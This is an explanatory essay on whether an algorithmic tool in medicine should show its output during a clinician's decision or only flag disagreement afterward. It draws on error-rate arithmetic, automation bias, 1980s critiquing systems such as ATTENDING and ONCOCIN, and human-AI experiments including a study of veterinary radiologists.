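# Failsafe or decision support: when an algorithmic tool should speak in a high-stakes human decision

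## The two designs and how they differ in use

Doctors, judges and social workers often make decisions using an algorithmic tool, a program that takes in data about a case and returns a score, a label or a recommendation. Such a tool can be designed to work in two ways. In **decision support**, the person can see the tool's output while deciding. In a **failsafe**, the tool shows nothing until the person has decided, and then displays a message only if its output disagrees with the decision. The choice of design affects what people see, what they have to do and which mistakes they are likely to make, even when the model is the same.

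### One X-ray under each design

A doctor in an emergency department is reading the chest X-ray of a patient with a cough. The hospital has a model that detects lung nodules, small round spots that are sometimes early cancers. The model scores each image from 0 to 100, and it gives this one 82 because of a faint spot behind the left collarbone.

With decision support, the doctor opens the image and the screen shows a box around the spot, with the score beside it. The doctor examines the boxed area and the rest of the lungs, weighs the score against what is visible, and writes the report. The doctor doesn't have to form a view before seeing the output. If the output sits in a separate window, the doctor can also ignore it, and many do. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, cites a review of clinical settings in which practitioners used decision support in only 34.2% of the events where they could have.

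With a failsafe, the doctor opens the same image and sees no box or score. The doctor reads it, concludes that it is normal and signs the report. The software compares the report with the model's score only after the doctor has signed. If the score were 10, the software would show nothing and the doctor would go on to the next patient. A score of 82 produces a **flag**, a message that the failsafe's output conflicts with the decision just made. The doctor must then reopen a finished judgment and either change it or keep it, which decision support does not require. Keeping it is an **override**, a decision to go against the tool's output. Some flags include the box and the score, while others report only that there is a conflict.

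A failsafe has requirements that decision support does not. It needs a threshold because it must convert every score into agreement or disagreement, whereas a doctor using decision support can treat a score of 55 as a mild hint. Its designers must also choose whether it responds only when the doctor has missed something, or also when the doctor reports a nodule and the model finds none. The decision must be in a form that software can read, and there must be enough time between the decision and the act for the failsafe to respond. In *Critiquing*, a dissertation proposal on computer advice for trauma surgeons, Gertner (1994) pointed out that physicians can rescind an order before anyone carries it out, so a comment on the order can still help the patient.

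A doctor who knows that the failsafe is running can also take the absence of a flag as a sign that the model's reading matches their own, and may become more confident in a reading that both got wrong.

### Who checks whom

In AI policy discussions, the usual safeguard is a human who checks a machine. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Debevoise & Plimpton Discusses the Myth of Artificial Intelligence Errors* gives the example of the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, under which people should monitor AI systems in case they fail. Supporting Families' *Using algorithmic decision tools in children's social care* (2019), a British government blog post, similarly describes social workers in child protection adding their own expertise to keep the algorithm's limitations in check.

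A failsafe reverses the roles, so the machine checks the human. The human still makes the final decision, because the machine can flag a report for a second look but cannot change it. The law firm's article on CLS Blue Sky Blog criticizes oversight rules for implying that whenever a human and a machine disagree, the machine must be wrong. The word "failsafe" suggests the opposite, that a flag means the human made a mistake. Disagreement alone doesn't show which of them is wrong.

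The term "decision support" is also ambiguous. *How Should Risks Posed by Decision Support Be Managed?* (Nystrom, 2020) defines clinical decision support as computerized systems that assist clinical decisions about an individual patient. That definition includes failsafes, and medical writers often use the term for alerts that arrive after an order. Decision support contrasts with a failsafe only in the narrower sense of output that is available during the decision.

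### Designs in between

Several arrangements share features of both designs, but they have received less attention than the models themselves. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a systematic review from Johns Hopkins University, finds that work on AI decision support has focused disproportionately on technical advances and has often overlooked how outputs match people's expectations.

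The design most similar to the failsafe is the **two-step workflow**. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) distinguishes "AI-first" decision-making, which starts with the recommendation, from "human-first" decision-making, in which people must make a provisional decision before they receive any recommendation. In the two-step workflow, the person records a provisional decision, then always sees the tool's output and may revise. Unlike a failsafe, it shows the output even when the tool agrees with the person. A doctor who calls an X-ray normal learns each time what score the model gave it, including the many times when the score was low. This takes a moment on every case, but the doctor sees how the model ordinarily performs as well as when it disagrees.

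The tool can also serve as an extra reader. In many breast-screening programs, two people judge every image independently, and a tool can join them or replace one of them. The software compares the readings, and any disagreement goes to **arbitration**, where one or more other people settle it. These people have no earlier judgment to defend, and the doctor who first read the image may never learn that the tool disagreed.

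The tool can also sort cases before anyone reads them, moving suspicious images to the top of the list or sending low-scoring ones to a single reader or to none. Nystrom separates tools that augment human abilities, as a microscope does, from tools that take over part of the work and leave people to monitor the result. Sorting is the second kind. It can influence even readers who never see a score, because a case's place at the top of the list hints that it is suspicious. Designers can combine these forms, and one German breast-screening system pairs sorting with a failsafe called a safety net.

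### Error rates and biases

Suppose that the hospital runs its nodule model on 1,000 X-rays and that 10 of the patients have a nodule. The **base rate**, meaning how common the thing looked for is among all cases, is 1%. **Sensitivity** is the share of real nodules that the model detects; at 90%, it detects 9 of the 10. **Specificity** is the share of nodule-free images that the model correctly leaves unmarked; at 90%, it leaves 891 of the 990 unmarked and raises 99 false alarms. The model has now marked 108 images and is right about 9 of them. Its **positive predictive value**, the share of positive results that turn out to be right, is 9 in 108, or one in twelve. In general:

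positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

In a clinic for heavy smokers where 100 patients in 1,000 have a nodule, the same model marks 90 true nodules and 90 false ones, so half of its positive results are right. Its sensitivity and specificity have not changed, only the patients have. For a failsafe, the figure that matters is the share of flags that are right. That share can be quite different from the share of the model's positive results that are right over all images, because a failsafe flags only images where the doctor has already reached the opposite conclusion.

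People, including experts, are bad at accounting for base rates. Gertner gives an example from research on medical judgment. A patient's symptoms are consistent with appendicitis but exactly match the textbook description of an extremely rare disease. Appendicitis is still the more likely diagnosis because it is so much more common.

Two psychological effects matter as much as the error rates. One is **automation bias**, the tendency to follow a tool's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Supporting Families illustrates it with a fictional London social worker, Molly, who takes a call about a child who has had bruises on her arms and legs for three weeks. The tool rates the child as low risk. Molly has misgivings but defers to the rating and closes the case.

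Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes an Ohio State University experiment that measured the effect. Participants monitored patients remotely and judged how likely each was to need urgent care. Accurate predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%. When the algorithm was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%, even though the participants also had explanatory data that did not support the prediction. The loss from a bad prediction can therefore exceed the gain from a good one, and whether the tool helps overall depends on how often it is badly wrong. A failsafe keeps predictions out of the doctor's first judgment, but automation bias can still occur because the doctor may give up a correct reading when a flag appears.

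**Anchoring** is the tendency for a person's final judgment to stay close to the first judgment or figure they encounter. For example, a doctor who would have put the chance of a nodule at 30% might settle on 60% after first seeing the tool's score of 82. Decision support anchors doctors on the tool's score, while a failsafe anchors them on their own reading, so a doctor who has just signed "normal" may give the tool's flag too little weight.

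### Consultation and critique in the 1980s

The builders of medical expert systems, programs that applied rules drawn from specialists' knowledge, were divided over these two designs before today's models existed. *Critiquing Based on Computer-Stored Medical Records* (van der Lei, 1991) describes both. In the consultation model, the program takes in patient data, asks questions and generates advice about diagnosis or treatment. In the critiquing model, the physician also submits the decisions they intend to make, and the program evaluates them and either expresses agreement or suggests alternatives.

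Perry Miller's ATTENDING, which dealt with anesthesia, was the first program called a "critiquing system." The physician entered a plan for a patient about to have surgery, and the program worked through the possible approaches, compared their risks and produced a critique in ordinary prose. In *Medical Plan-Analysis*, Miller (1983) saw potential social, medical and medicolegal advantages in critiquing over systems that in effect try to tell a physician how to practice. *ATTENDING* (1983), the journal article on the same system, suggests that critiquing "may prove more acceptable clinically" and may avoid some drawbacks of the same three kinds.

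Gertner sets out the view of medicine behind this approach. Anesthesia seldom has one correct plan, and the choice may depend on a doctor's experience or on details of the patient that no knowledge base holds. If a program presents its answer as the right one, some doctors will take the advice too literally, without evaluating it, and others will tire of solutions they disagree with and stop using the program. Miller later applied the method to radiology in a program named ICON. A radiologist entered the findings from a chest X-ray and a proposed diagnosis, and ICON returned a discussion of how well the findings fitted the diagnosis and which further findings would help to clarify it.

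ONCOCIN began as a consultation system that recommended cancer treatment based on established protocols. Doctors sometimes had good reason to depart from those protocols, and they complained about having to justify each override. In a 1983 paper, Langlotz and Shortliffe described adapting the system to critique doctors' plans instead. The revised program still worked out its own treatment plan, but it withheld the plan and prompted the doctor to enter theirs. It then compared the two step by step, listed the significant differences and explained any that the doctor asked about by translating the relevant rule into English. Gertner thought this manageable before a treatment session but too slow for an emergency, because the doctor had to request the critique item by item.

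ATTENDING confirmed the decisions it rated acceptable and criticized the rest, so it was closer to the two-step workflow than to a strict failsafe. The HELP system, which Hagglund (1993) counts as a variant of critiquing in *Introducing expert critiquing systems*, was closer to a failsafe. It monitored treatment decisions and generated an alert whenever it detected a contraindication, a reason not to give the treatment. Gertner's design for the trauma program TraumAID likewise responded only to significant problems.

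She argued for it by pointing to two defects in showing doctors the program's full plan. Doctors have no need to read the plan unless something is wrong with their own. And once they depart from it, the program has nothing more to offer, just when a warning might be most useful. Doctors did make errors that a warning might have caught. When expert judges compared the care that 97 patients had received with TraumAID's plans for them, they rated the care unacceptable in 14 cases and the plans in 4.

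Hagglund notes that a critiquing system is typically harder to build than one that only recommends a plan, because it must assess a broad variety of plans as well as derive a preferred one. However, it can be useful even with only partial knowledge of a field, or where experts disagree. A failsafe built on a modern classifier avoids most of the extra work of building a critiquing system because it only has to compare two labels, but it does not give the doctor a reasoned comment on their own plan.

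The builders based their preference largely on users' complaints and their own expectations, and the tests that followed mostly measured the quality of the comments. Van der Lei's HyperCritic and eight physicians reviewed the same general practitioners' records on high blood pressure. HyperCritic missed some points that the physicians raised, but according to Gertner the comments it did make correlated highly with their opinions. *Design of a bi-directional methodology for automated assessment of compliance* reports that two diabetes experts both judged 89% of the comments from a recent system, DiscovErr, to be important. Sound comments are necessary for better decisions, but neither result shows that doctors who received them decided better. The two designs have partly merged in everyday software. According to *Clinical Decision Support*, systems for managing outpatient orders can combine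 critiquing and consulting.

The argument for a failsafe is that it protects independent judgment. The doctor examines the whole image before any score can steer the reading, and the tool takes up the doctor's attention only when their conclusions differ. The argument against a failsafe is that it gives people too little information to decide on. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) begins with a CT scan that a physician judges normal and an AI system marks as abnormal. It reports that other philosophers have found such cases difficult because a physician who doesn't know how the algorithm reached its result can hardly tell how much weight to give it.

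## What a disagreement tells the person who receives it

A doctor who signs "normal" and then receives a flag knows that one of the two readings is wrong. The chance that the doctor is wrong depends on how accurate the doctor and the model are and how often they make the same mistakes. When the condition is rare, the base rate can matter more than either factor.

### The chance that the tool is right

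Let h be the share of cases that the person gets right unaided, and t the share that the tool gets right. Suppose there are only two possible answers, such as "nodule" and "no nodule." Suppose also that errors are independent, so the tool is no more likely to err on an image that the person has misread than on any other. With two answers, a disagreement means that exactly one of the two is right. Only the tool is right in t(1 − h) of all cases, and only the person is right in h(1 − t). The tool's chance of being right when they disagree is therefore:

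chance that the tool is right = t(1 − h) ÷ [t(1 − h) + h(1 − t)]

CLS Blue Sky Blog gives the example of a dermatologist and a skin-cancer program that each judge 90% of moles correctly but make different mistakes. If their errors are independent, only the program is right in 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, of cases, and only the dermatologist is right in another 9%. They therefore disagree on 18 moles in 100, and the program is right in half of those cases. A dermatologist who was 90% sure of a judgment should be 50% sure after learning that the program disagrees. If both were 99% accurate, they would disagree much less often, but the program would still be right in half of the disagreements.

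Now suppose the person is right 85% of the time and the tool 95%. Only the tool is right in 0.95 × 0.15, or 14.25%, of cases, and only the person is right in 0.85 × 0.05, or 4.25%. The tool is therefore right in 77% of disagreements. Its accuracy is only ten points higher, but the odds favor it by more than three to one because the person makes three times as many errors.

The absence of a flag is informative too. When the doctor and the tool are each 90% accurate, both are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%, so a doctor who gets no flag is right almost 99% of the time.

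*The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* (Marwaha, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a difficulty that the same arithmetic explains. An algorithm can outperform physicians only by contradicting them, yet physicians do not know how to use output that conflicts with what they already believe. The difference t − h equals the share of cases where only the tool is right minus the share where only the person is right, so it is zero if the two never disagree.

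When there are more than two possible answers, a person and a tool can disagree and both be wrong. Suppose there are three possible diagnoses, the doctor and the tool are each 90% accurate, and each divides its errors evenly between the two wrong answers. When they disagree, the tool is right slightly less than 49% of the time, the doctor is right equally often, and both are wrong almost 3% of the time.

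### When both make the same mistakes

Independence is a strong assumption. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026), a paper on models that adapt to their users, assumes a version of it and describes it as particularly plausible for easy cases, where people make few mistakes and make them at random. But a failsafe is most useful on hard cases, and a faint spot behind a bone may be hard for both doctors and models to detect.

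Suppose that half of 1,000 images are easy and half are hard, and that a doctor and a model are each right on 99% of the easy ones and 81% of the hard ones, so each is 90% accurate overall. Even if their errors are independent within each half, both are wrong on about 18 images, rather than the 10 expected if their errors were independent across all 1,000. They disagree on about 164 images, of which 154 are hard. A doctor who is told that the model disagrees is therefore probably looking at a hard image, and needs to know how accurate each of them is on hard images, not just overall.

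Shared errors also affect the flags, because when the person and the tool are both wrong in a two-answer case, they agree and there is no flag. The table shows the effect for the person who is 85% accurate and the tool that is 95% accurate as more of their errors coincide.

| Both wrong | Only the tool right | Only the person right | Tool right when they disagree | Both right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
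| 0.75% (independent errors) | 14.25% | 4.25% | 77% | 99% |
| 3% | 12% | 2% | 86% | 97% |
| 5% (every tool error shared) | 10% | 0% | 100% | 94% |

If a tool is more accurate than the person using it, then the more their errors overlap, the more likely the tool is to be right when it disagrees. But it also disagrees less often and catches fewer mistakes, and its silence is weaker evidence that the person is right. If the person and the tool are equally accurate, overlap removes as many cases where only the person is wrong as cases where only the tool is wrong, so the chance that the tool is right when they disagree stays at 50%.

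This kind of overlap between human and AI errors appears in real data. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed ten datasets on tasks that included diagnosing skin lesions and detecting faked videos. On average, the AI was wrong in 23% of cases and wrongly disagreed with the person in 13%. Both were therefore wrong in about 10% of cases, compared with about 7% if their errors had been independent. This calculation uses rounded averages over very different tasks, so it indicates only the direction of the effect.

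The same problem affects groups of AI tools. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) points out that advisers with similar errors can be unanimous and wrong more often than they would be if their errors were independent, and that users who see only the verdicts cannot tell whether a unanimous panel is right. Adding a second model to a failsafe may therefore do little to make its silence safer to rely on.

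### Flags for a rare condition

The formula covers disagreements in both directions, but many failsafes flag a case only when a person may have missed something. If the base rate is low, most of these flags can be false alarms even when the tool is good.

An invented screening program covers 10,000 people, 60 of whom are ill. The reader finds 48 of the ill and misses 12. The reader also calls back 300 of the 9,940 healthy people and passes the other 9,640. The tool then checks everyone the reader passed, and flags 5 of the 12 missed patients and 96 of the 9,640 healthy people. About 5% of its 101 flags are therefore right.

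This tool leaves 99% of those healthy people unflagged and finds almost half of the patients that a trained reader missed. Its flags are usually wrong because the reader has already removed most of the ill people from the group. About 1 person in 800 in that group is ill, compared with about 1 in 20 of those the tool flags. A flagged person is forty times as likely to be ill as the average person in the group, but the reader is still probably right. The other 7 missed patients are among the 9,551 people the tool does not flag.

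Overall accuracy would be a very poor guide here. The reader is correct for 96.9% of the 10,000 people, while a worthless program that called everyone healthy would be correct for 99.4%. That program would disagree with the reader 348 times and be right in 300 of those cases, but it would find none of the patients the reader missed. To judge a failsafe, a hospital needs to know how many of the reader's misses it catches and how many false flags it raises.

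### What the person gains by yielding

A flag changes the outcome only if the person yields to it, meaning that they change their decision to match the tool's output. Yielding corrects an error when only the tool is right and introduces one when only the person is right, so:

net gain = (share of cases where only the tool is right × rate of yielding there) − (share of cases where only the person is right × rate of yielding there)

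In the earlier example, the person is right 85% of the time and the tool 95%, with independent errors. Someone who always yields gains 14.25 − 4.25, or 10 percentage points, and reaches 95%, the accuracy of the tool alone, because the tool in effect decides every flagged case. Someone who never yields gains nothing from the tool. Someone who yields to half of the flags at random gains 5 points. Yielding at any fixed rate, regardless of whether the flag is right, leaves the final accuracy between the person's and the tool's.

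For the pair to be more accurate than either the person or the tool alone, the person has to yield to a larger share of right flags than of wrong ones. Suppose the person yields to 70% of right flags and 20% of wrong ones. If person and tool are both 90% accurate, the gain is 6.3 − 1.8, or 4.5 points, and the pair reaches 94.5%. With the 85% person and the 95% tool, the same rates bring the pair to about 94.1%, which is much better than the person but slightly worse than the tool, because the person rejects a greater number of right flags than wrong ones.

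Experiments have found something similar to the second result. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. Pairing the two improved results where people alone had been better than the AI. Where the AI alone had been better, the pair did worse than the AI alone. A person can therefore do better with a tool than without it and still do worse than the tool would have done alone.

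In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analyzed, the AI rightly disagreed with people in 21% of cases and wrongly disagreed in 13%. People yielded in 34% of the first group and 20% of the second, so the advice raised their accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points. Always yielding would have raised it by 8 points, and yielding only when the AI was right would have raised it by 21.

Counting correct decisions treats all errors as equally bad, but often they are not. In the invented screening program, always yielding would find 5 more patients and call back 96 more healthy people, so the number of correct decisions would fall by 91. Yielding would still be worthwhile if missing an illness were at least 20 times as bad as an unnecessary callback. The law firm's article on CLS Blue Sky Blog applies this reasoning to moles. Shaving off a mole for a biopsy is a minor procedure, so it may be best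 to do it if either the doctor or the machine suspects cancer. A breast biopsy is more painful and costly, so the same share of correct flags might not justify one.

### The argument that a flag is a poor basis for deciding

These formulas describe results across many cases, but the doctor has one X-ray and one flag, and usually doesn't know t, h or how far their errors overlap. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, observe that it is becoming less clear what physicians should do when their diagnosis is in "faultless conflict" with a diagnostic system's output.

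No single author states the whole argument that a failsafe leaves people with a poor basis for deciding. Its parts come from the literature on disagreement with medical AI, and together they run as follows:

1. When a flag appears, the person has already used the evidence they have about the case.
2. A bare flag, one that comes without a score, a location or a reason, adds one bit of information: the tool's output is different.
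3. To settle the disagreement, the person needs either new evidence about the case or knowledge of who is more reliable in such cases.
4. A bare flag supplies neither.

It follows that someone who receives a bare flag has no good basis for either keeping the decision or changing it.

In a commentary for the Modern War Institute, the management professor Michael Santoro makes a similar argument about people who oversee machines. He writes that an operator under extreme time pressure, with no more information than a targeting system has, cannot reliably override its individual decisions. If contextual cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier's judgment, he argues, engineers could in principle build them into the model. Both arguments assume that the person has no further information. Santoro concludes that people should exercise their judgment mainly when they design a system and set its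 rules. This advice is less useful to a doctor who has to decide about a patient today.

### Oversights and differences of judgment

The weakest premise is that the person has already used their evidence. A doctor can have the whole image on the screen without having examined all of it, perhaps because a nurse interrupted before the doctor reached the area behind the left collarbone. Missing a spot there would be an **oversight**, an error in which the person fails to notice or use available evidence. In a **difference of judgment**, the person has considered the evidence and drawn a different conclusion from the tool's. For example, the doctor may have seen the spot and taken it for a place where a rib crosses a blood vessel.

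If a doctor has missed a spot on an image, a second look can confirm the oversight. The doctor sees the spot for the first time, changes the report because of it, and could explain the change to a colleague who had never heard of the model. That meets a standard in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, which holds that clinicians should be able to justify accepting or rejecting a recommendation on grounds other than that the system produced it. If the doctor had already seen the spot but judged it differently from the model, a second look shows the same spot as before, so a doctor who then yields to a bare flag has no other reason for changing the report.

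The law firm's article describes a workflow for reading mammograms that guards against oversights, though it doesn't use that word, by including a warning after the radiologist's decision. Radiologists are better than the machine overall at judging which suspicious scans matter, but the warning is there because they are not better when they are tired, distracted or rushed.

How much a failsafe can help depends heavily on what proportion of the doctor's errors are oversights. Suppose that doctor and model are both 90% accurate and read 1,000 images with independent errors. The model flags 180 images, and 90 of the flags are right. Suppose also that 60 of those 90 involve oversights, and that a second look exposes all 60 and never misleads the doctor. The doctor then corrects 60 errors and keeps every other reading, which raises accuracy from 90% to 96%. If none of the errors are oversights,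 each of the 180 flags has an even chance of being right, and the doctor has no way to tell which ones are.

Finding nothing on a second look is also informative. Once the doctor has corrected the 60 oversights, 120 flags remain, and the model is right about only 30 of them. Its chance of being right has fallen from 50% to 25%, so a doctor who carefully looks again because of a flag and finds nothing new has a fair reason to keep the original reading.

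Real second looks are less reliable than this. Anchoring may lead the doctor to search half-heartedly, and automation bias may lead them to mistake a harmless shadow for a nodule. Either would weaken the inference. A bare flag also makes the search harder because it doesn't show where to look. Overall accuracy also doesn't show the mix of errors, since one doctor with 90% accuracy may make mostly oversights and another hardly any.

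Some decisions have no answer that a second look or later events could confirm. In the law firm's article, a banker rejects an applicant with little credit history whom an AI tool would have approved after considering other payments. If the bank refuses the loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. A flag could still expose an oversight, such as a misread income figure. Otherwise, the disagreement is about how much risk the bank wants to take, which is a question for its lending policy.

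### How much one bit can carry

A bare flag gives only a yes-or-no message by definition, but that message can be very informative. In the invented screening program, a flag raises the chance that a person is ill from 1 in 800 to 1 in 20. For many diseases, that would justify a second look, though not necessarily treatment.

The greater loss is that a bare flag leaves out the model's probability. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a "peer model," in which clinician and algorithm address the same task and their answers have to be balanced. One way to balance them is to average the probabilities that each assigns to the possible diagnoses. Suppose a doctor who gives a nodule a 45% chance signs "normal," and the model gives it 90%. The average is 67.5%, which favors a nodule. Another doctor who signs "normal" gives it 5%, and the model gives it 55%. The average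 is 30%, which favors "normal." Both doctors would receive the same bare flag, although the first should probably change the report and the second should not. Averaging works only if the probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, about 90% of the images to which the model gives a 90% chance show nodules.

A bare flag is even less helpful when there are more than two options. Pozzi and colleagues describe a fictional physician, Dr. Parker, whose 75-year-old patient has a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. Dr. Parker favors close monitoring without drugs, but an AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Knowing this, Dr. Parker can consider a compromise, such as a short course of the drugs. If she knew only that the system disagreed, she couldn't tell whether it recommended more treatment or a different kind.

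### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have long debated what people should do when someone equally competent, with the same evidence, reaches a different conclusion. According to the equal weight view, each should give the other's opinion as much weight as their own and become less confident. According to the steadfast view, a person may keep their conclusion if they have assessed the evidence well. For two parties who are each 90% accurate, the equal weight view and the formula both imply that the doctor's confidence should fall to 50%. This leaves open which diagnosis the doctor should write down.

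Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens brought this debate to medical AI in 2020. Pozzi and colleagues recount their example, in which a dermatologist and an algorithm classify the same skin lesion differently and with similar confidence. Grote and Berens found the algorithm's answer hard to weigh, but wrote that deferring to it "would seem like a reasonable choice" because several expert clinicians' opinions had probably gone into training and testing it. This argument from reliability gives the dermatologist a general reason to trust the algorithm but no evidence about the lesion, and its strength depends on whether those experts knew more than the dermatologist examining the patient.

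When two equally experienced physicians disagree, they can explain their reasoning and may discover each other's errors and blind spots, according to the systematic review *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*. In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) say experts resolve disagreements through this exchange of reasons, which an opaque diagnostic system cannot take part in. They describe such systems as accurate but "unchallengeable," so they would have another physician give an opinion whenever physician and system disagree. An exchange of reasons is new evidence in the sense of premise 3, so their account supports the premise. It also suggests a remedy, because a flag that pointed to the spot and named the features behind the score would give the doctor something to challenge.

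In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand (2022) object that Kempt and Nagel ask for justification only when the physician and the AI system disagree. The two can reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or by coincidence, and both can be wrong. Physicians who treat the system's output as confirmation therefore need a reason for doing so. Jongsma and Sand add that if agreement required as much justification as disagreement, every case would need another physician's opinion, and the time AI was supposed to save would be lost.

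For a failsafe, the objection means that doctors should not treat the absence of a flag as proof that they are right. The arithmetic only partly supports this. Two parties with 90% accuracy and independent errors are right in almost 99% of the cases where they agree and in 50% of those where they disagree. That is a good reason to spend more effort on disagreements, and Jongsma and Sand accept that agreement may in general justify more confidence. But if the two parties share half of their errors, they are right in only about 94% of the cases where they agree, and the tool will not flag the errors they share. A hospital could estimate the number of these errors by rechecking a sample of the unflagged cases, which would take far less time than getting a second opinion on each one.

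The model of two equals with the same evidence often doesn't fit medicine. Dr. Parker can see that her patient is stable and has heard that the patient is worried about bleeding, while the AI system may be relying mainly on the scan. Pozzi and colleagues distinguish disagreements about what counts as evidence, about how much weight it deserves and about values. Dr. Parker's judgment and the system's recommendation may both be meant to reduce risk, but she is concerned about bleeding and the recommendation guards against another clot. Accuracy statistics cannot settle which risk matters more to this patient. Pozzi and colleagues also reject the assumption that every disagreement needs a winner. The physician can suspend judgment, repeat a test, adjust a dose or refer the patient to a specialist. Premise 3 is right about what it takes to settle a disagreement, but a doctor can sometimes act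 well without settling it.

### Learning who is more reliable

The hospital could keep a record of earlier flags and tell doctors how many were right for each type of image. Doctors could then estimate roughly how likely a new flag is to be right, even if the flag itself gives no explanation. Pozzi and colleagues mention a similar proposal, in which indicators of a system's reliability can justify relying on its output even though nobody can see how the system works.

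Such records have limits. The invented screening program produced only 5 right flags from 10,000 people, so dividing them by age or type of abnormality would leave almost nothing to count. Funer (2022), in *The Deception of Certainty*, also describes an "epistemic gap" between statistical findings and a particular patient, who may be an outlier. Physicians narrow this gap with background knowledge and can explain to the patient how they did so. Funer accepts that accuracy alone is often enough to justify using an algorithm, but argues that some medical decisions, perhaps most, also require understanding how it reached its result.

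Without a record, doctors will judge the tool by the outputs they see, and a failsafe gives them a misleading sample. In the screening program, the reader would find that about 95 of every 100 flags were wrong and might reasonably conclude that the tool was poor. The reader would not see the thousands of healthy people the tool correctly left unmarked. A two-step workflow avoids this because it always shows the output.

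The poor-basis argument therefore holds for a bare flag on a difference of judgment, when the person has no record of earlier flags and no way to get more evidence. It is much weaker for oversights. It also doesn't favor decision support as such, because a doctor who sees a score of 82 while reading the X-ray still has to work out how far to trust it, and a failsafe could show the same score and the same box with its flag. Only decision support lets the doctor use that information during the first reading, but if the doctor then adopts the model's mistake, there will be no disagreement to alert anyone to it.

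## Whether the person or the tool judges first

Researchers give people the same cases and the same tool and change only when the output appears. They measure how often people copy the tool's mistakes when they see its output early, and how often they ignore its corrections when they see it late. Most of these experiments compare decision support with a two-step workflow rather than a failsafe, but they still show how people react when a tool contradicts a judgment they have just made.

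### Nineteen veterinary radiologists

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment of this kind with professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, each read 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings each image showed. Eleven of them saw the tool's output together with the image. The other eight recorded provisional decisions on all 33 findings, then revealed the output and could revise their decisions. The tool gave a confidence figure for each finding and marked those at 60% or higher with a red triangle. The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had previously labeled the image had reported it.

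| Measure | Output shown at once | Output shown after a provisional decision |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that matched the tool | 91% | 89% |
| Findings marked by the tool that the radiologist also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy over all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the tool was right (findings that radiologists seldom dispute) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the tool was wrong (the same findings) | 62% | 66% |
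| Wish for a second opinion on a finding that the tool had not marked | 11% | 6% |
| Images on which the radiologist called the tool useful | 36% | 17% |

The gap in agreement looks small because most findings were absent from most images, and both groups usually left those unreported. The tool's influence is easier to see around the 60% threshold. Radiologists who saw the output at once reported 20% of the findings that the tool scored just below 60% and 48% of those it scored just above. In the other group, the figures were 25% and 40%. Scores on either side of the threshold are almost the same, so the red triangle probably accounts for much of the larger jump. Its extra influence on radiologists who saw the output at once was mostly on less urgent findings. When the tool marked a finding that needed immediate care, the two groups reported it at nearly the same rate, 67% and 65%.

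The radiologists who judged first hardly used the tool. They changed only 70 of 10,560 provisional decisions, equal to about 5% of the number on which they and the tool had differed. In 47 of these changes they added a finding that the tool had marked, and in 18 they removed one that it had not marked. The researchers found no sign that the radiologists were more likely to revise a decision when the finding was critical or difficult.

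Overall accuracy is again a poor guide, since a radiologist who reported no findings would have scored 93%. The positive predictive value, the share of reported findings that were actually present, is more informative. It was 42% for the radiologists who saw the output at once, 39% for the other group, and 52% for the tool alone. The experiment was too small to establish whether the difference between the two groups of radiologists was real.

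Radiologists who saw the output at once were also more likely to want a colleague's opinion on a finding that the tool had not marked. For critical findings, the rate was 22%, compared with 9% among those who judged first. This matters because a colleague can bring in new evidence. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but those who judged first rated the tool's contribution to their speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the other group.

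Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people disregard late advice because they have to stop, reassess and reaffirm a diagnosis they have just completed. However, eight people is a small group. The radiologists had no patient history and only one view of each dog, and they knew their answers would not affect any animal's treatment. They also had to go through the tool's output on every finding, including the many where they agreed with it. The researchers mention an alternative that would show only the disagreements, as a failsafe does, but did not test it.

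Earlier experiments used laypeople and gave mixed results. As Fogliato and colleagues recount, Green and Chen found in 2019 that asking people for a prediction before showing them the tool's recommendation slightly improved their performance. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues found that people who decided first followed wrong advice less often. Another experiment from that year detected no effect of the order.

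### Following wrong advice and dismissing right advice

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names the two mistakes people can make when a tool disagrees with them. "Over-reliance" means giving up a right decision to follow wrong advice. "Incorrect self-reliance" means keeping a wrong decision despite right advice.

Nobody can identify mistakes copied from the tool without a record of what the person decided provisionally, before seeing its output. Under decision support, when a wrong report matches a wrong score, the hospital can't tell whether the doctor copied the mistake or would have made it anyway. A failsafe and a two-step workflow both record the doctor's first judgment, so the hospital can count each kind of error.

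The veterinary experiment shows how the order trades one error for the other. On the findings that radiologists seldom dispute, those who saw the output at once were 2 percentage points more accurate when the tool was right and 4 points less accurate when it was wrong. If the tool is right in a share p of cases, then:

gain from seeing the output at once = 2p − 4(1 − p) = 6p − 4 percentage points

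The gain is about 1.6 points with a tool that is right 94% of the time, and zero with one that is right two-thirds of the time. With a tool that is right 60% of the time, there is a loss of 0.4 points. The break-even point is very rough because the four accuracy figures have standard errors of 1 to 4 points. But any change that simply makes people follow a tool more helps when the tool is right and hurts when it is wrong.

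Reducing both errors at once is harder, because the design has to help people tell good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment that varied how the AI presented its advice. People overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. The presentation changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they distinguished its correct advice from its mistakes.

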